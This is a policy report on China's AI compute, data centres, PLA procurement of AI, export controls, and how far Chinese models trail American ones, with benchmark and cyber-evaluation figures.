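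Power in Ulanqab costs 0.3 to 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, or about 5 US cents. Alibaba's manager claims that a one-gigawatt data centre there saves 5 billion yuan a year compared with other cities. Such a centre uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the claimed saving is 0.57 yuan per kilowatt-hour. He must be comparing Ulanqab with cities that charge around 0.9 yuan, which seems high for a large industrial customer.

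The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the inland governments of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres with Chinese chips, but not for those with foreign chips. Companies had complained about how much electricity the Chinese chips used, and a discount of that size would offset most of the extra cost.

American developers often wait years for a grid connection. Yew and Wen cite the International Energy Agency's estimate that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, and waiting times for important grid components have doubled in three years. According to Caixin, building a data centre takes 12 to 24 months in America. In China it takes 6 to 12 months, or as little as 100 days if factories supply most of it in ready-made modules. OpenAI has warned Washington of an "electron gap" with China,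 though as a builder of data centres it has a commercial interest in faster permits.

At the largest American site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's xAI got round the delays by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the start of land clearing to February 2025 and the first working cluster, with about 110,000 Nvidia processors, to October of that year. Huawei took 20 months to go from cleared land to its first working building at Horinger. Colossus 2 had the advantage of an existing building, but the comparison gives little support to the idea that American AI projects are stuck waiting for power.

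### Horinger and Colossus 2

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated Horinger's capacity mostly from satellite images. They measured the cooling equipment on four buildings that looked suitable for AI. Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so the cooling capacity indicates how much power the servers can draw, which was up to 286 megawatts. The images also suggested that three of the four buildings were running, with signs such as vapour above a cooling tower and coloured smears where fans were turning.

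Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the power of the three working buildings at 170 megawatts, assuming that about 76% of their racks are occupied, the reported rate for the surrounding area. Assuming also that Huawei installs chips four months after selling them, Cottier and Bye estimated that the buildings contain 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. If each 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100, the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

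| | Huawei Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Power for computing equipment | 170 megawatts | 946 megawatts |
| Main chips | Ascend 910C | Nvidia B200 and B300 |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | about 480 | about 1,180 |
| Projected H100-equivalents | 141,000 in early 2028 | 1,824,000 in early 2027 |

The 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% to 13% of Colossus 2. Horinger may not be China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates 108,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of Colossus 2, at a privately built campus that ByteDance may be using. If Epoch's projections are right, Horinger will have about 8% as much capacity in 2028 as Colossus 2 will have in 2027.

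Colossus 2 uses 5.6 times as much power as Horinger and gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt, so it has about 14 times as much computing in total. With Nvidia's newest chips, Horinger could have about 200,000 H100-equivalents on its present power supply, but it would still be far behind because it is smaller.

Huawei's sales are better evidence of a chip shortage than the site's size, since a company can have many reasons for building a modest site. Matching Colossus 2 would take about 1.46 million Ascend 910Cs, but by the end of March 2026 Huawei had sold only 907,000 to all its customers. Matching it would also take 2.3 gigawatts of power. China plans to add an average of 300 gigawatts of generating capacity a year, so that is about three days' worth of construction, or perhaps two weeks' worth because wind and solar plants run only part of the time.

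Other projects face the same shortage. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) describes a finished site for the Chinese developer Z.ai that uses only domestic chips and has so far switched on only part of its capacity. Filling a gigawatt at Horinger's ratio would take about 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what Epoch expects Huawei to produce this year. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (TechNode, 2026). That is half of Epoch's estimate for this chip's 2026 output, and it would give DeepSeek about as much computing power as Horinger has now. According to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026), Huawei has also put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it can't meet demand at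 home.

### What would make cheap power count

Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre. At Ulanqab's highest price, running Horinger's 170 megawatts all year would cost about $77 million, not counting cooling. Epoch puts the capital cost of the site at $6.4 billion, or roughly $1.3 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years. Epoch seems to assume that Chinese sites cost as much per megawatt as American ones, but Bloomberg says Chinese sites are generally cheaper. Even if the site cost half Epoch's estimate, halving the power price would save the owner an amount equal to only about 6% of the annual equipment cost.

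Cheap power would matter much more if China could get more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million imported H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029, and could fill some of the world's largest data centres. The chips and their servers would need around 4 gigawatts. An American developer might wait years for a new connection of that size, while China could probably supply the power from existing plants. A sharp rise in Chinese chip production would have a similar effect, provided memory output grew with it. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 the performance of each chip will start to replace memory as Huawei's main constraint.

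China's power surplus would also matter more if grid delays left American companies with chips they couldn't power. Rhodium expects those delays to limit new supply until 2030, but they haven't stopped the largest projects so far. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists three American sites that can already draw more than 800 megawatts each, roughly the average demand of the city of San Diego.

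### Idle centres and mismatched chips

Many local governments and inexperienced investors rushed to build AI data centres in 2023 and 2024, some with little idea who would use them. MIT Technology Review, citing two Chinese news outlets, reported in March 2025 that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was unused. In July 2025 Reuters reported utilisation of 20% to 30%, and more than 100 cancelled projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023. None of these figures comes from a national audit, but they all indicate that much equipment was idle while China's leading developers complained of a shortage.

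Computing capacity could sit idle during a shortage because it often didn't suit what developers needed. Training a large model takes thousands of identical chips in one place, but many local centres had only a few hundred chips of different makes. Others were too far from users for quick inference, or had operators who couldn't keep a cluster running. Planning for new centres continued despite weak demand. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes projects, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, designed around chips that the projects' owners could not legally import.

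Beijing has tried to correct this. In July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. The NDRC began a nationwide review of data-centre projects, and officials hoped the national platform would find customers for the surplus. That November Reuters reported that regulators had told state-funded data centres less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. The instruction should reduce the mix of chips in future centres, but it also sends more buyers to Huawei, which already can't supply its existing customers.

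Defenders of the building programme can reply that a half-empty data centre is reserve capacity. The building and its grid connection last for decades, while AI chips become outdated in about five years, so it makes sense to have the parts that take longest to build ready first. Epoch assumes that filling a finished building with servers takes only three months. If Washington relaxed its export controls or Chinese chip factories improved, companies could install the new chips almost as fast as they arrived.

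Many of the existing buildings would need expensive work first, though. At Horinger, Huawei put up nearly identical three-storey buildings in three zones, but those in the northern zone have few cooling towers. Cottier and Bye think these northern buildings are unlikely to contain powerful AI chips, because modern AI servers use more than ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary ones. Chips already sitting idle in local centres are a waste of money, because they lose value even when unused.

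Demand has probably absorbed part of the surplus since 2025. Data centres in Ulanqab used 85% more electricity in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, although this is weak evidence of demand for small centres in less favoured provinces.

### Why counting data centres misleads

China had 633 large data centres, 60 AI computing centres and 14 national supercomputing centres in 2023, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). These counts do not distinguish a hall of ordinary web servers from a cluster of 100,000 AI chips. Ulanqab has 84 projects, but all the city's working data centres together used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, an average of about 920 megawatts. Colossus 2 alone has slightly more than that available for its computing equipment. The 39 centres planned in western China would together have about a tenth of Colossus 2's computing power if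 they obtained every planned chip.

Floor space is also a poor measure of computing capacity. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026) describes a visit to a cluster in Zhengzhou, built by the Chinese company Sugon, that fits 100,000 AI processors into a hall of about 2,000 square metres. Power in megawatts is a better measure but can still mislead. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) estimates that a site near Beijing has 169 megawatts, almost exactly the same as Horinger, but only 32,000 H100-equivalents, because Alibaba fills it with Nvidia's H20 chips. For inference, the H20s are equivalent to more than 32,000 H100s.

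Beijing's 2025 computing target of 300 exaflops can't be compared directly with the total of 2,185 exaflops. The target was set for calculations on 32-bit numbers, whereas recent AI totals normally use 16-bit numbers, so the comparison would make China's progress look far greater than it was.

### Do military users draw on these data centres?

The firmest evidence of military links concerns the state's supercomputing centres, which predate the AI building boom. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology built the Tianhe supercomputers that civilian centres in Tianjin and Guangzhou operate. BIS put both centres on the Entity List in 2015. In April 2021 it added four more, including the one in Zhengzhou, and linked them to supercomputers that Chinese military organisations use. Sugon has been on the list since 2019, when BIS noted that the company had publicly acknowledged military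 customers. Its new Zhengzhou cluster is part of a national supercomputing network, but that doesn't show that the PLA uses the cluster.

There is much less evidence about the newer commercial sites. Cottier and Bye say only that Horinger probably serves many kinds of user. The Pentagon lists China Mobile and China Telecom, which would run most of the planned state data centres, as Chinese military companies. As with Alibaba and Tencent, the listing doesn't show who uses a particular cluster.

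The rest is inference. State-owned operators could reserve capacity for a weapons developer if the Party told them to, and China's 2010 mobilisation law lets the government requisition civilian property in a war. A national platform would make spare capacity easier to find. But a shared network is poorly suited to secret data, and the PLA would be unwise to let a wartime command system depend on a few large buildings that commercial satellites can photograph. Contractors and military universities could more plausibly use civilian sites for unclassified research.

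## How does the Chinese state direct civilian AI work to the military?

The Communist Party sets the aims and could order almost any Chinese company to help the PLA. But the public record mostly shows the PLA buying AI through small advertised contracts. State-owned defence companies win most of the money, while hundreds of smaller firms win nearly half of the contracts. Some of China's best AI developers may never need to deal with the PLA, because the PLA can download their models for free.

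### From a Party decision to a contract

China's civilian ministries answer to the State Council, not the Central Military Commission, though both hierarchies are under the Party leadership headed by Xi. A military unit that wants help from a university's computer-vision laboratory usually has to deal with an institution that a civilian ministry supervises. The policy of military-civil fusion is meant to connect the two hierarchies by encouraging civilian companies, universities and technology to serve the military, and vice versa.

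*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the idea to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state weapons makers to also produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007. Xi has put more weight on using civilian strengths to modernise the military, and in 2017 he became chair of a new Party commission for fusion. Beijing now uses the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public. Outsiders don't know why, but the policy's aims seem unchanged.

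Those aims reach ministries and companies through five-year plans. The fifteenth, for 2026 to 2030, directs Party bodies to take "extraordinary measures" to make China technologically self-reliant, according to *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026). The plan also promotes AI Plus, a programme to build AI into the country's main economic sectors. The State Council's August 2025 guidelines for AI Plus set targets of 70% use of AI agents and AI-enabled devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The guidelines cover six fields, including industry, science and public services, but not defence. The PLA benefits indirectly because the programme gives it more experienced suppliers to choose from.

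The Central Military Commission draws up a separate and mostly secret plan for the armed forces. Its Equipment Development Department and the equipment departments of the individual services turn that plan into orders. Since 2015 the PLA has run a public website for weapons and equipment orders, and it has another for general purchases. Companies bid, and the PLA announces the winner. Some notices name a single supplier without competition, and in others the buyer is a state defence conglomerate.

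There are around ten of these conglomerates, each with many subsidiaries. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), which makes radars and command systems, has dozens of research institutes and hundreds of commercial companies. The conglomerates work closely with seven public universities known as the Seven Sons of National Defence. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also runs much of China's civilian technology policy, oversees all seven.

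A newcomer needs security clearances and licences before it can do sensitive work, and for most of the PLA's history only the conglomerates could compete for major weapons contracts. Small companies still have good reasons to bid. According to McFaul and colleagues, a firm that completes a public contract may get invitations to secret ones, and military sales often have higher margins than civilian ones. Registered suppliers can also get subsidies.

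State money also reaches AI companies through investment funds. In January 2025, state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, in addition to the chip and data-centre funds, and provinces have their own funds. Such investment can lead to a weapon, as it did with the drone maker Sichuan Tengden. A former deputy director of a state aircraft-design institute founded the company in 2016, and the governments of Fujian and Guangxi invested heavily in it. It later sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001. McFaul and colleagues call the sale one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete military system.

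### Who wins the contracts

McFaul and colleagues collected the 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024 mentioned in the first section. The 2,090 notices that included a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. This is roughly $268 million a year, less than 0.1% of even the Pentagon's lower estimate of Chinese defence spending.

The study sorted the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts into three classes. State-owned enterprises are companies that describe themselves as state-owned. Research institutions are mostly universities and institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The remaining companies, which report no state ownership, are "nontraditional vendors". The number of contracts for state-owned enterprises in the table below is calculated from their average contract value and the share of their contracts that had no price.

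| Class | Organisations | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average disclosed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

State-owned enterprises won about a quarter of these contracts but 63% of the disclosed value. Most of the research institutions are also public, so organisations under some form of state control received roughly three-quarters of the money. CETC alone won 90 contracts. The research institutes and laboratories inside the conglomerates won 121 contracts worth $132.9 million, more than half of the value won by state-owned enterprises.

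The nontraditional vendors are mostly young and small. Two-thirds were founded after 2010, and 208 of the 214 firms with less than $10 million in registered capital are in this group. Only one nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20 or more contracts. It is a former subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that has been on the US Entity List since 2019. iFlytek sold its shares in the subsidiary in 2021, but the new owners included iFlytek executives. Other leading vendors were PIESAT, which analyses satellite images, and the drone maker JOUAV.

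Only five of the 338 organisations have their headquarters in Zhejiang, the home province of Alibaba and DeepSeek. Beijing has 97, and most of the rest are in provinces with an established defence or electronics industry.

The Seven Sons universities won 114 contracts. But the PLA also buys from universities that foreign partners have usually thought safe to work with. Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, 14 had a "medium" or "low" risk rating from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which tracks Chinese universities' defence links, and eight weren't in its database. East China Normal University, rated low, won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings.

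### What the contracts show about fusion

The study is good evidence that the PLA buys AI from well beyond its traditional suppliers, but much weaker evidence that fusion policy caused this. McFaul and colleagues say the cause is unclear. China's technology industry grew enormously over the same years, so the PLA would have found more small AI companies to buy from under almost any policy. The pattern isn't especially recent either, since CSET's earlier study of 2020 purchases found that most AI suppliers were private companies founded after 2010.

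The level of competition is also hard to judge. Each of the three classes won just over 60% of its recorded bids, which McFaul and colleagues take as evidence against the idea that state firms face few rivals. But they calculated the rates only for organisations that had won at least twice, which pushes all three rates up. More than 2,200 other bidders won nothing, and the study doesn't sort them by class. Each notice also lists at most three bids.

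The "nontraditional" class includes companies with ties to the state. Tengden has provincial investors, and McFaul and colleagues expect that many of the others have informal or hidden state ties. The "AI-related" label is broad enough to cover data collection, virtual reality and hardware that might run AI, so a contract for a fairly ordinary drone can qualify. Most of JOUAV's 12 contracts were for drones and related equipment.

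The public notices leave out classified purchases, which probably include the most important ones. If the conglomerates dominate classified work as they have long dominated major weapons, their true share of the money is well above 63%. Demand appears to be growing. The PLA published 1,039 notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20% (the study's text gives 16%, which doesn't match its counts).

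The large number of suppliers makes them hard for American officials to sanction. The United States has not sanctioned the vast majority of the vendors and research institutions in the study. It could add them to the Entity List one by one, but a small software company can re-register under a new name more easily than a shipyard can.

### Zhipu and the PLA's cyber force

Contacts that don't lead to a public contract leave no award notice. On 20 November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives described a possible case of such contacts involving Zhipu, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, which also calls itself Z.ai. The description is in an annex to the *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) of the House Select Committee on China.

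According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the annex describes several visits to Zhipu's headquarters by people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand that the bureau's work includes signals intelligence, cyber-espionage and electronic warfare. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and the company, but they do not say what the visitors discussed.

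In American intelligence reports, "moderate confidence" normally means the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not good enough for a firmer judgement. The visitors could have come to commission cyber tools or for routine technical support. The PLA had wanted Zhipu's models since at least October 2024, when it issued a procurement notice for their use on a military office network. The House Homeland Security Committee, the other committee behind the report, notes that American government testers rated Zhipu's newest model the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks. But anyone can download that model, so the bureau would have needed another reason to visit, such as customisation or early access to the next model.

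IANS's story includes no response from Zhipu. When the United States put the company on the Entity List in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise China's military, Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis.

A second annex covers state support for AI developers. In their foreword, the committees' two Republican chairmen write that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with the help of state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Zhipu, for example, raised money in March 2025 from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu, none of which is its home city. Such support helps a developer survive and gives officials influence over it, but it doesn't show that the company works for the PLA.

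The purchasing records in the report suggest that the PLA often doesn't need the developers' help. In May 2026 it asked for comments on a project to run models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax on an internal network with no internet connection. If the models are open-weight, a contractor can set this up without telling their developers. A military tender that names DeepSeek is therefore evidence that the PLA wants to use its models, but little evidence of the company's loyalties.

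### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Congress ordered the Pentagon to keep a list of companies with links to the Chinese military. It is called the 1260H list, after a section of the defence law that created it. In June 2026 the list grew from about 130 names to 188, according to ABC News' *Pentagon adds tech giant Alibaba, electric car maker BYD* (2026). The additions included Alibaba, Baidu and the robot maker Unitree. *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* (Stan, 2026) reports that the memory manufacturer CXMT and the carmaker Nio are also on the list.

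Being on the Pentagon's list imposes no formal sanctions, according to Ynet's *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties* (2026), and the companies can still do business in the United States. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign contracts with them directly, and from 30 June 2027 the ban also covers their goods and services bought through other suppliers. Few of these companies sell much to the Pentagon, so the damage is mainly to their reputation.

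The list doesn't restrict what listed companies can buy, either. BIS decides that separately, which is why CXMT still has access to some American chipmaking machines.

The Pentagon's reasons for listing a company can be weak. It named Alibaba, Baidu and BYD for their affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The law counts such an affiliation as a contribution to military-civil fusion if the company also adds to China's defence industrial base. But the ministry regulates much of Chinese industry, and nearly every large technology company deals with it. Unitree qualified because it had accepted government help through its status as a highly innovative smaller company, which more than 14,000 Chinese firms hold.

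Alibaba denied military ties and threatened legal action, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). Baidu also rejected the military label. Liu's *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (2026) found that Chinese companies mainly feared that tougher sanctions would follow. The Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security".

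The argument for a broad list is that American officials often can't detect a company's military ties until it has already helped the PLA. Beijing's stated policy is to draw on civilian companies, and those that help the PLA have strong reasons to hide it. But a list based on this reasoning mostly identifies companies that could help the PLA, whether or not they do.

### Data as a state resource

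AI systems need data as well as chips, and in 2020 the Party began to class data as a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. In 2023 the government opened a National Data Administration to increase its use. Since 2024 companies have been able to record data as an asset in their accounts, which gives them a reason to organise and sell it. A planned national data catalogue would help buyers find it.

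The PLA spends a good deal of its AI money on data. One CETC institute won a $5.1 million contract for a system to gather and use "big data", about 20 times the average contract in CSET's study. PIESAT won work on analysing data about the sea. Civilian data of this kind can be directly useful to a navy, but most of the data Chinese internet companies hold is not. A model can't learn to recognise an American destroyer on radar from shopping records, so the PLA has to collect and label its own data for that purpose.

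The state can also demand data. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 puts the strictest controls on "core data" that bears on national security, and leaves the rules for military data to the Central Military Commission. Data can therefore move from a civilian company to the military much more easily than in the other direction.

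Strict state control can hinder AI development. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that a Chinese regulator is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached the American AI company Anthropic. A developer that uses a foreign model has to send it text, which may include material Beijing wants to keep in China. If the regulator punishes the two companies, Chinese developers will have to be more careful in using American models, even where those models help them catch up.

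### Beijing's own export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published draft controls on the export of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), China would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for highly sensitive settings such as national defence. It could restrict exports of models with 2 trillion parameters or more, or with certain world-leading capabilities. Under Chinese rules, exporters of restricted technology need a licence.

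The draft doesn't name any models, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters. A developer could keep its next model just below the limit, as Nvidia did when it designed the H20 around the American thresholds. The limit on capabilities would be harder to avoid but also harder to define.

The draft conflicts with the State Council's call for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The House committees see that call as a plan to make foreign companies depend on Chinese models. Once a model's parameters are published, people in any country can download them, and officials can't withdraw those copies, so the controls would mostly affect future releases.

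The commerce ministry cited national security and the prevention of misuse. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the move could be a response to Western demands for sovereignty over AI and other key technologies. The ban on exporting defence agents would protect tools the PLA already has, but the restriction on large models could matter more to it. If developers stopped publishing their best models, military contractors would need the developers' cooperation to get them, and the state's power to direct companies would become much more important.

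### How the Pentagon buys from AI companies

The Pentagon also depends on commercial AI. In July 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The combined maximum of $800 million exceeds the total of all disclosed prices in CSET's two-year sample, although the Pentagon may spend less than that and the sample excludes secret contracts. Since 2015 the Pentagon has had an office for buying from commercial technology companies, and it uses flexible agreements that avoid many of its normal purchasing rules. Like the PLA, it still gives most of its money for major weapons to a few large defence contractors.

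American companies can publicly refuse military work. Google let its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, expire after staff protests in 2018. In early 2026 Anthropic would not allow the Pentagon to use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The US government can pressure companies, and under the Defense Production Act it can require them to put defence orders first, but companies can challenge the government in court and in the press.

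A Chinese company has no comparable protection. The Party has committees inside most large firms, state funds own shares in many AI developers, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to side with a company against the Central Military Commission. Chinese developers may have private doubts about military work, but outsiders would rarely hear about them, so it is difficult to judge how willingly they cooperate.

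### Direction or competition?

Many American officials attribute China's progress in AI to a plan in which Beijing sets a goal, directs money, companies and talent towards it, and persists for decades while democracies change course. Some evidence supports this view. Chinese officials have told data centres to remove foreign chips and have discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's, and an American president would struggle to do either. Such quick orders work best when a resource is scarce and the state controls access to it.

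Lin argues that market forces have driven China's rise in AI as much as the state has. He counts about 5,100 AI firms, which compete so fiercely that Chinese commentators call it "involution", a contest that exhausts everyone and benefits few. ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% in May 2024, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. In 2026 DeepSeek permanently cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75%. Companies also offer millions to hire researchers from their rivals.

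In Lin's account, local governments add to the confusion. More than 30 provincial-level governments back their own favourites, often against Beijing's priorities. Anhui's AI plan gives competition with other regions as the reason for its investments and doesn't mention national security. The same rivalry partly caused the half-empty data centres described in the previous section.

The government's record of choosing winners supports Lin. In 2017 it named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek as its first national AI champions and gave each a field to lead. Alibaba became one of the best developers of large models, but DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot and MiniMax were start-ups that didn't exist in 2017. The PLA now asks for these companies' models, among others, by name. iFlytek has links to the PLA's most successful nontraditional vendor, so official favour may help companies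 more in winning military contracts than in building the best models.

Bribed officials may well choose worse products for the military, even when orders from above come quickly. In July 2023 the Equipment Development Department publicly asked for tips about corruption in its purchasing since October 2017, and the Party later expelled the general who had run the department for most of that time. McFaul and colleagues describe the results of a decade of procurement reform as mixed.

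Competition seems to explain the quality and low price of Chinese models better than central direction does. State direction matters more for the supply of chips and electricity, and it gives the PLA a claim on whatever the market produces. In peacetime the PLA has mostly exercised that claim through purchases, but a crisis could change this. China's legislature revised the National Defence Mobilisation Law in August 2026, and the new version took effect on 1 October. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026*, thinks the revision probably allows Beijing to requisition civilian resources even without a war, and that Beijing could use the law to mobilise AI and drone companies. Seizing drones or computing time would be fairly simple, but a company's engineers would need much longer to adapt their software to military systems they have never seen, unless they had already started.

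## How close are Chinese AI models to the best American ones?

The best Chinese AI models are probably five to nine months behind the best American ones. The gap was smaller on some tests in the first half of 2026, but the difference in scores grew quickly between October and December. Chinese developers stay this close with far less computing power by using it efficiently and, in part, by training their models on the outputs of American ones. They also publish the parameters of many of their leading models, so the PLA and other armed forces can run those models on their own machines.

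### The gap in months and in points

Testers measure the gap in months by finding an American model that performs about as well as the Chinese one and counting the time between the two releases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, compares models using tests of mathematics, science, software and hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of six months. CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April, about eight months behind.

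Epoch AI used an index that combines dozens of tests and found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap varying between four and 14 months. It also compared closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download, and found that the open-weight models lagged by an average of only four months in early 2026. The three leading open-weight models that April were all Chinese.

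*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a rougher estimate in late November, putting the possible gap at up to nine months. The gap may be smaller in hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. Its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, which its American developer had withheld as too dangerous five months earlier.

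The testing company Artificial Analysis scores AI models on its Intelligence Index. The gap between the scores of the best Chinese and American models grew over the year.

| 2026 | Best Chinese model | Best American model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Kimi K2.5: 47 | GPT-5.2: 51 | 4 |
| April | Kimi K2.6: 54 | GPT-5.5: 60 | 6 |
| October | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | 12 |
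| December | MiniMax-M4: 47 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | 18 |

The January scores appear in *GLM-5 Scales Up*, and the April ones in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Artificial Analysis changed its tests during the year, so scores from different versions of the tests can't be compared. The change lowered Kimi K2.6's score from 54 in April to 43 in June, though the model had not gotten worse.

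In October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5, which draws 60% of the score from tests with secret questions or answers and gives more weight to long practical tasks. The best open-weight model had been 3 points behind the leader on the previous version and was 12 points behind on the new one. The change of test therefore explains most of the wider gap in October.

The growth from 12 to 18 points is different, because both figures come from version 5. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a Chinese commentary from 8 December, attributes it to a series of American releases in November. The top American score rose by 7 points in about six weeks, while the top Chinese score rose by 1. Chinese developers also released new models, Zhipu's GLM-5.4 on 2 December and MiniMax-M4 on 3 December, but neither reached the top ten.

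### After the Pentagon's statement

The Pentagon wrote in its December 2025 report to Congress that Chinese progress on language models in 2024 had "narrowed the performance gap" with the leading American models, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs*. News articles still cite this judgement, but it describes models that are now about two years old.

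For the next several months, most public measures showed Chinese models close to the best American ones. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% in Stanford University's annual AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena, a popular public ranking, and cost 40% less. But within a week, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, so the headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) was an overstatement.

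As late as 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a record-low gap of about 3%. Artificial Analysis published its harder index less than three weeks later.

### What public tests miss

Small percentage gaps can be misleading when both models get nearly everything right. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and two American models show how much the measured gap depends on the choice of test.

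| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

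On the science test, GLM-5.2 is only 4 points behind GPT-5.5 but makes nearly twice as many mistakes. The gap is much larger on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. This may be because questions from public tests can end up in a model's training data, and developers prepare their models for well-known tests. But the gap is also large on ExploitBench, which is public, so this can't be the whole explanation. Chinese models also do worse on harder and longer tasks.

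Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. A model that has a 98% chance of completing each step of a 32-step task will finish the whole task about 52% of the time. At 95% a step, it will finish only about 19% of the time. A single-step test would show a difference of only 3 points between these two models.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test run jointly by the American office, CAISI, and Britain's AI Security Institute. Each model had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the two strongest American models. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder for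 all the models.

Public rankings also leave out models that American companies haven't released. Mythos Preview was one of these, and it scored far higher than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench. CAISI also tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. Its results show roughly what the American government could get from these models, which matters more in a military comparison than what the public can buy. Chinese developers may also hold back strong models, but outsiders have no scores for them.

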